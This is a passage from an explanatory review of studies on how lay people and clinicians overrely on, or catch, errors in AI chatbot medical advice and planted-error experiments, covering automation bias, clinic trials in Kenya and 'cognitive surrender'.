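The people using these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Their accuracy on the course of action did not differ significantly from the control group's for any model. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

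The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, as saying that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial supports the narrower conclusion that people who used a chatbot had a worse idea of what might be wrong than people who used a search engine. Both groups often said they would seek the wrong kind of care, and there was no measurable difference between them in where they would have gone for help.

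### Where the conversations went wrong

To find out why people did so much worse than the models, Bean and colleagues searched all the conversations for names of medical conditions. They also read 30 in full, one for each combination of model and scenario. They found three kinds of failure: users left out facts, models gave wrong advice, and users did not follow correct advice.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to the answer. Like the stroke patient in Switzerland, several users asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely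 to discuss.

Doctors learn to ask about what a patient leaves out, since patients may not know which symptoms matter. The models asked too few questions to make up for what users omitted. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a commentary, attributes this to training, which teaches a model to continue the text it is given and to be helpful, neither of which leads it to identify missing information. The trial did not test this explanation.

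The models also made mistakes. Two first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Two others focused almost entirely on a minor term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

It is not always clear whether the user or the model was at fault. Two participants given a scenario about bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding, so the first participant had left out an important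 fact. Even so, the symptoms they did report should have been enough for GPT-4o to ask a question or give a warning.

Sometimes users received a correct answer and did not use it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of the users' final answers included one. Roughly half or more of the users who saw a relevant condition therefore left it out of their answer.

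### Why the trial gives no catch rate

Unlike researchers who plant errors, Bean and colleagues did not control which answers were wrong, and each model's answer depended partly on what the participant typed. A participant who chose the wrong course of action may have believed bad advice, prompted bad advice by leaving out a symptom, or ignored good advice. One who chose the right course may have caught the model's error or followed a correct answer. The final scores don't separate these cases, so they measure how well a person and a model perform together.

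The number of conditions suggested and listed gives a rough estimate of how well people separated right suggestions from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0%, or about 0.75, were on the doctors' list and 1.46 were wrong. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7%, or about 0.51, were right and 0.82 were wrong. If everything they listed came from the chat, they dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 32% of the right ones. Cutting the list to the same length at random would have dropped about 40% of each.

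By this estimate, people were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Some of the conditions they listed must have come from their own knowledge, so they probably dropped more of the chatbot's suggestions than these percentages show. The doctors also listed only the conditions they thought relevant, and a suggestion missing from their list was not necessarily harmful to consider.

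The estimate also helps explain how people lost correct advice. They saw a short list in which about two out of three suggestions were wrong. All the suggestions were written in the same confident style, and the participants had no medical training to help them choose. People who trust fewer suggestions on such a list reject right ones along with wrong ones. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

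Some participants could tell right advice from wrong without medical training, because they knew the patient's symptoms and could compare them with what the model wrote. One held back a symptom and used it later to test the conditions the model suggested. Another, using Llama 3 for a scenario about kidney stone pain, saw that the model had misread the symptoms and steered the conversation to the right answer.

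People with a real illness might do better or worse than the participants. They can feel where it hurts and answer follow-up questions that a written scenario does not cover, and they have far more reason to be careful than participants, who were paid £2.25. They may also be frightened, or hoping for a particular answer, as the stroke patient was. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues say the results could differ for rare ones.

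### Judging a single answer

How well a conversation with a model goes depends on both how well the user asks questions and how well they judge the answers. An experiment at MIT tested only the second by showing people finished answers. For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, answer them too. The numbers below come from the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

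Four doctors marked each AI answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy. Based on these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. The inaccurate group included answers that most of the doctors had marked "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than clearly wrong.

The researchers then picked 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers by doctors. In one experiment, 96 people each evaluated ten of these without knowing who had written them. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it and how likely they would be to follow it.

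| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If judging an answer invalid counts as rejecting it, people rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers, 5% of the accurate ones, and 19% of the answers written by doctors. Accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity and trust, while inaccurate AI answers scored about the same as the doctors' answers. Differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant.

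Many of the doctors' answers were hurried notes with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers, which may have put the doctors' answers at a disadvantage. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, tone or a standard measure of reading difficulty, so readers had few surface differences to judge by. One patient with air trapped under the skin asked whether an operation to reduce lung volume would fix it. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the operation might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds cautious but leaves out the likely cause.

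In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. Recognizing AI writing is a different skill from recognizing a medical error.

Participants were imagining somebody else's problem and only rated what they would do. A real patient knows more about the problem and might look further before acting. Participants rated how likely they were to search for more information at an average of 3.88 for inaccurate AI answers and 3.65 for accurate ones, a difference that was not significant.

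Another experiment found a gap between lay and expert judgment. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes how Zada and others gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete symptom descriptions like those people type when trying to diagnose themselves. Both expert and non-expert judges considered only 31% of its 94 answers correct, and the two groups agreed on only 34%. According to the review, Zada and others did not measure whether anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late.

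### What has changed with newer models

Both main experiments used outdated models. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, and Bean and colleagues collected data between August and October 2024. Better models give fewer wrong answers, which helps users who follow their advice. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will. Users can still leave out an important detail, such as the sudden onset of a headache, or overlook the one useful line in a long answer.

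Tests without people may not show how real patients would do. When the same experiment was repeated with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, far better than the real participants. They also did well or badly on different scenarios from the real participants, so their scores could not predict where people would have trouble.

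Several tests of more recent systems had no human users, so they show only what advice a person might receive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, its advice was less urgent than it should have been. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. It correctly recognized typical emergencies such as strokes. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms.

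A person who followed that advice exactly would have delayed care in about half of the emergencies. The researchers chose the scenarios and variations to stress the system, though, so the share in everyday use may be lower. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the number of failures such tests find depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the model's ability.

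*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5, a later model than those in the Oxford trial, did best. Many answers were accurate and safe, but all three models sometimes understated how urgent a problem was or made major safety errors, especially in acute cases, where a reader has the least time to check.

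A trial from October 2026 used a current model with real patients and addressed the facts that users leave out. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues had 802 American adults discuss their health with a chatbot in a Google app before seeing a doctor. One version followed a set procedure in which it collected background on the patient's condition, helped draw up questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. The other used the same model with few instructions. Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating preferred the structured version's conversations, and patients also rated that version higher. It matched its answers to the patient's own health context more often, in 98.9% of cases.

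The result suggests that a chatbot can draw out more of what a doctor needs to know if its designers build the questions in. But everybody in the trial used a chatbot, and the ratings covered the conversations and how prepared the patients felt. Tan and colleagues did not measure how often patients noticed a wrong answer or overlooked a right one. The patients were also due to see a doctor afterwards, while the man with the sodium bromide had no such check until he was in the hospital.

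## Doctors reviewing AI drafts and diagnoses

Health systems that adopt language models usually rely on doctors' training to catch errors. The model drafts a reply or suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician reads it first and decides whether to use it. Clinicians should catch more errors than most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom, because those people have no training to judge the answer. But clinicians review many drafts in a day, and most of those drafts are fine, which may make the occasional error easier to miss.

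### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the bias to attention, since people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to think about.

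The clearest measurement of the effect of experience comes from a mammogram study that involved no language model. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work Sánchez reviews, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

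| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided and 39% with an AI that had failed to flag them.

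The use of AI may not fully explain why wrong advice misleads doctors. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer the messages patients send through online portals. In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review AI-drafted replies. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

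Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed replies. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of them. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits alone are therefore poor evidence that a doctor has checked the content.

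The ketoacidosis draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which might have been reasonable for another child. Doctors could find the error only by considering what the symptoms in the parent's message meant, and five of the 20 caught it. But the doctors also did badly at catching the misspelled medicine, which was visible in the draft itself.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors grew less vigilant because most of the drafts had no errors. The study had no comparison group of doctors writing their own replies, so it is unclear how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft.

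### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Training in AI use might make doctors more careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors saw the recommendations unchanged, while the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

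Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

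These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered the average score on each of the other three by about 28 points. Reading the advice was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors may never have seen the errors meant for them.

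The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap between the groups reflects help the second group never received rather than harm. Sánchez adds that because every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that trained doctors were still vulnerable to AI errors, but not whether the training helped.

### Doctors who answered before seeing the advice

In an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

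Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors gained 104 right answers when CORA was right and lost 17 when it was wrong. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it 65% of the time, a measure called relative self-reliance. None of those who had started out wrong found the right answer in these cases. The doctors caught at least 34% of CORA's errors, and probably more, since some may have rejected its wrong answer for a different wrong one.

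The cited passages seem to have strongly affected whether doctors kept their own right answer when CORA's was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the doctors rated the passages after reading CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already changed their minds.

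Doctors did better in another dermatology experiment, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues tested nearly 800 people with an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that with explanations, lay people's accuracy improved by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who have the textbook knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a novice the explanation "may become part of the evidence".

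Xu's team also found that doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before deciding for themselves. Deciding first seems to help, but it was not enough in Chanda's experiment, where every doctor did so. The difference may be that Xu's doctors read the AI's own explanation, while Chanda's read passages from medical texts, which doctors have better reason to believe.

### Doctors who did better with AI

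Seeing the advice first is not always a disadvantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs and comment on the differences. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone and 82% after getting the AI's analysis as a second opinion. A separate group who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The two AI groups did not differ significantly overall, but the group who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

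Nobody planted errors in this trial, and the AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who relied on it were usually getting good advice. Relying on it still lowered scores in a few cases. Among doctors who got the second opinion, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it was meant to be, which limits its use for catching the doctor's mistakes. In a sample of the cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had read the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it had not.

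An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, using ordinary GPT-4, found almost no benefit. Its 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The reason the doctors gained so little is uncertain, but they evidently did not use some good advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, reports that reluctance to take advice from algorithms appears in 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. Experts may therefore catch more errors because they are better at recognizing wrong advice, or just because they accept less advice of any kind.

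Doctors would have made some of the errors they seem to take from an AI even without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

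When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), a catch rate of 43%. But when the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still reached the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37), so the assistant may have misled some doctors or none.

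Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among up to three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The gain came from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter, doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it had no reference material, which biases the comparison in its favor.

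### Clinics in Kenya

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a GPT-4o tool into its medical records system. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year diploma, could send the tool their notes and get feedback on diagnosis and treatment.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 of these visits from mid-2024. In 115 of them (7.8%), the tool recommended something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine. The clinician seemed to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. If partial adoption counts as a miss, the catch rate was 42%.

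That 42% may not reflect much checking. The clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all 1,469 visits, even though 99% of its management advice fit local guidelines. They ignored harmful advice no more often than they ignored the tool in general. However, the reviewers had to infer from the notes whether clinicians had adopted the advice, and a clinician may already have planned the same unsuitable treatment.

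The reviewers also found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes. The tool's feedback led clinicians to reduce or remove a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice entered the record in 67. Follow-up found that the advice had not harmed any patients.

In a randomized trial in the same clinics, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without a newer version of the tool that gave its feedback automatically (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients, not a significant difference. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

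Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, which marked an officer's entry it classed as wrong or harmful. They rated only 42 of the tool's responses unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Most of the 716 must have concerned advice that the experts had rated safe, so underreliance was far more common in these clinics than overreliance.

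### From simulations to ordinary working days

Planted errors are much more frequent than real ones. They made up 22% of the drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan, while harmful advice occurred in 7.8% of visits in Kenya. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found in an older test that 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients would have been unsafe if left unedited. If doctors missed two thirds of those, the share they missed in the simulation, about 47 of every 1,000 drafts would go out unsafe.

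The real number could be higher, since doctors may check less when errors are rare. It could also be lower, since doctors often know the patient, and a patient who gets a strange reply can write back or call.

One trial in which the AI was rarely wrong had a more encouraging result, though it tested an image model, not a language model. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Pathologists can check a prediction by looking at the tissue image, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis in the diagnostic experiments takes nearly as much reasoning as making one.

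The time allowed does not obviously explain the differences among these results. The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case and those in Everett's study took 10 to 12, close to the median of 11 minutes for a whole consultation in the Kenyan trial. But the simulations lasted an hour or two at most, and none tested doctors at the end of a full clinic.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. It reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves, which gives busy doctors a reason to edit less.

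In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, 141 respondents used software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. While 41% corrected nearly all of the documents, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Doctors can report only the errors they noticed, so the survey doesn't measure how many they missed. According to *From authoring to editing*, studies of these tools have mostly measured time saved and the burden on doctors, and have not measured whether clinicians catch the errors.

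## Experiments with deliberately wrong chatbot answers

AI models tend to make mistakes on questions that people often find hard too, so when readers miss a mistake, the difficulty of the question may be as much to blame as the AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, giving many people the same question and randomly showing each person a right or a wrong answer.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

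In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments at the Wharton business school with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each of which was one person's attempt at one puzzle. Shaw and Nave preregistered their predictions and planned analyses for all three experiments. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an intuitive wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought.

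Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, gives the best-known example. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5p. The tempting answer is 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions of seven such puzzles, which made it harder for people who knew the originals to answer from memory.

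Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It answered other questions normally. Participants typed in their own answers and could ignore the chatbot.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it in a little over half of the trials. After opening it, they followed its answer in 92.7% of the trials where it was right and 79.8% of those where it was wrong. The catch rate was therefore about 20%, and the underreliance rate was about 7%.

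People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The last two figures include trials in which people never opened the chat, so they understate the effect of the chatbot's answers on people who read them.

Accuracy fell by 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, when the chatbot gave wrong answers, but people opened the chat in only 52.8% of those trials. If the chatbot made no difference to people who left it closed, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points in the trials where they opened it. People followed the wrong answer in 80 of every 100 trials where they opened the chat. By this rough calculation, they would have solved the puzzle without the chatbot in about 27 of those 80 trials, and would probably have got it wrong anyway in the other 53.

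Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so nobody can tell which trials belong to which group. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes more generally that when a person's own answer already matches the AI's, no one can infer whether the person relied on the AI.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers, which they rated at the end from 0 to 100. The average was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, although people with the chatbot had solved only about half of the puzzles. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident, so they do not seem to have noticed the errors.

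### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call this behavior *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but still judge the result. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave propose treating AI as a third system that can replace either.

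The measure of surrender pooled all three experiments and included only trials in which people had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these trials, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer in 7.1%. The 73.2% is lower than the 79.8% above because it also covers the later experiments, which included a condition that made people more careful.

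| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| 2. No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| 2. 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| 3. No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| 3. Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 42.3% |

The time limit in the second experiment made people worse at the puzzles, but it hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 46.9% of people with no time limit got the right answer, compared with 32.6% of those with 30 seconds. The people with 30 seconds followed the chatbot's right answers less often, perhaps because some ran out of time to type them in.

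Shaw and Nave count every followed wrong answer as "surrender", which would include someone who thought about the bat and ball, settled on 10p and then found that the chatbot agreed. The 73.2% is a good measure of overreliance, but it probably overstates how many people stopped thinking, as the word "surrender" suggests they did.

Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had less than a quarter of the odds of people with the lower score. People who scored higher on a measure of how much they enjoy hard thinking opened the chat less often and did better when the chatbot was wrong.

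### Rewards and immediate feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. They caught 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice as many as the other participants did. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

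The reward and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot. Each participant had one puzzle without it, and 64.2% of those with the reward and feedback solved it, compared with 42.4% of the rest. When the chatbot was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%, so wrong answers lowered the success rate by about 19 points in the first group and 12 in the second. The comparison is rough because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it does not suggest that the reward and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

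Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on its own. In one of their experiments, 420 students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. For the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on it the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

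In half of the conditions, students learned the correct answer after each question. In half, they discussed the question with the AI, and in the rest they saw only a one-line message naming the AI's answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

| AI's record on the first four questions | Discussion, with feedback | Discussion, no feedback | One-line message, with feedback | One-line message, no feedback |
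|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant. With feedback, students who had seen the AI make four mistakes mostly kept their own answer, while two thirds of those who had seen it get four right gave up a correct answer to follow it.

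People learn from feedback how reliable an AI has been, which protects them only if it has been unreliable. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so its users were often reminded to be careful. With a chatbot that errs once in fifty answers, feedback would mostly confirm that the answers were right, and it might make people less likely to catch the wrong one. Outside an experiment, people also rarely learn at once whether an answer was right. Warnings and forced pauses are easier to build into a chat window, but they don't show people whether a particular answer is wrong.

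### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money without feedback, using a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent them. The chatbot used Step 3.5 Flash, and four of the experiments used its saved answers. Participants could always decline to answer.

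In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% with it. In the others, they declined between 17% and 36% without it, and never more than 6% with it unless the researchers paid for accuracy. Across all the groups not paid for accuracy, accuracy fell from 27.5% without the chatbot to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports these figures side by side, but they come from different combinations of the five experiments.

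The fall in accuracy shows that people gave up some answers they would have got right on their own. If the chatbot had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the number of right answers would not have changed.

In three of the experiments, some groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people with the chatbot declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%, and answered 16% correctly, up from 11%. They also asked the chatbot for help on fewer of the six questions, 4.5 instead of 5.3.

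At those rates, the average person with the chatbot would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided the loss by declining every question.

In the last experiment, the chatbot's answers appeared automatically to everyone. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 7% right. If every answer on display was wrong, they must have rejected at least 8% of them. With payment, they must have rejected at least 21%. The true catch rates may be higher, since some people may have typed in a different wrong answer.

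Payment alone therefore raised the minimum by about 13 points, while payment and feedback together raised the catch rate in the puzzle experiment by 22 points. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap fits Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback matters. People can also solve a puzzle with more effort, whereas someone who doesn't know the answer to a film question has nothing to reason from.

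### Errors in summaries and travel plans

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in tasks closer to everyday use. They gave 77 people from two universities a chatbot based on GPT-4 and 15 minutes for each task.

In the quiz, participants ranked 15 objects by how much they would help someone survive on the moon and in a desert, doing one ranking with the chatbot and the other without it. The chatbot gave an altered version of an expert ranking. For the moon, it put a box of matches third, although the experts had put them last because nothing burns without air. In the second task, participants summarized an article about sneezing, and the chatbot's summary had 11 errors that they could find by comparing it with the article. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's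 suggestions had 20 errors, such as wrong ticket prices, which participants could check online. Whenever someone questioned an error, the chatbot defended it.

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how people who passed on few errors worked differently from those who passed on many. They recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and had software group together similar stretches of activity. Several differences stood out:

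- In the summary and travel tasks, some of the people who passed on few errors spent the first seconds reading the task itself. Nobody who passed on many errors showed this pattern. One careful participant later wrote of already having a rough outline in mind.
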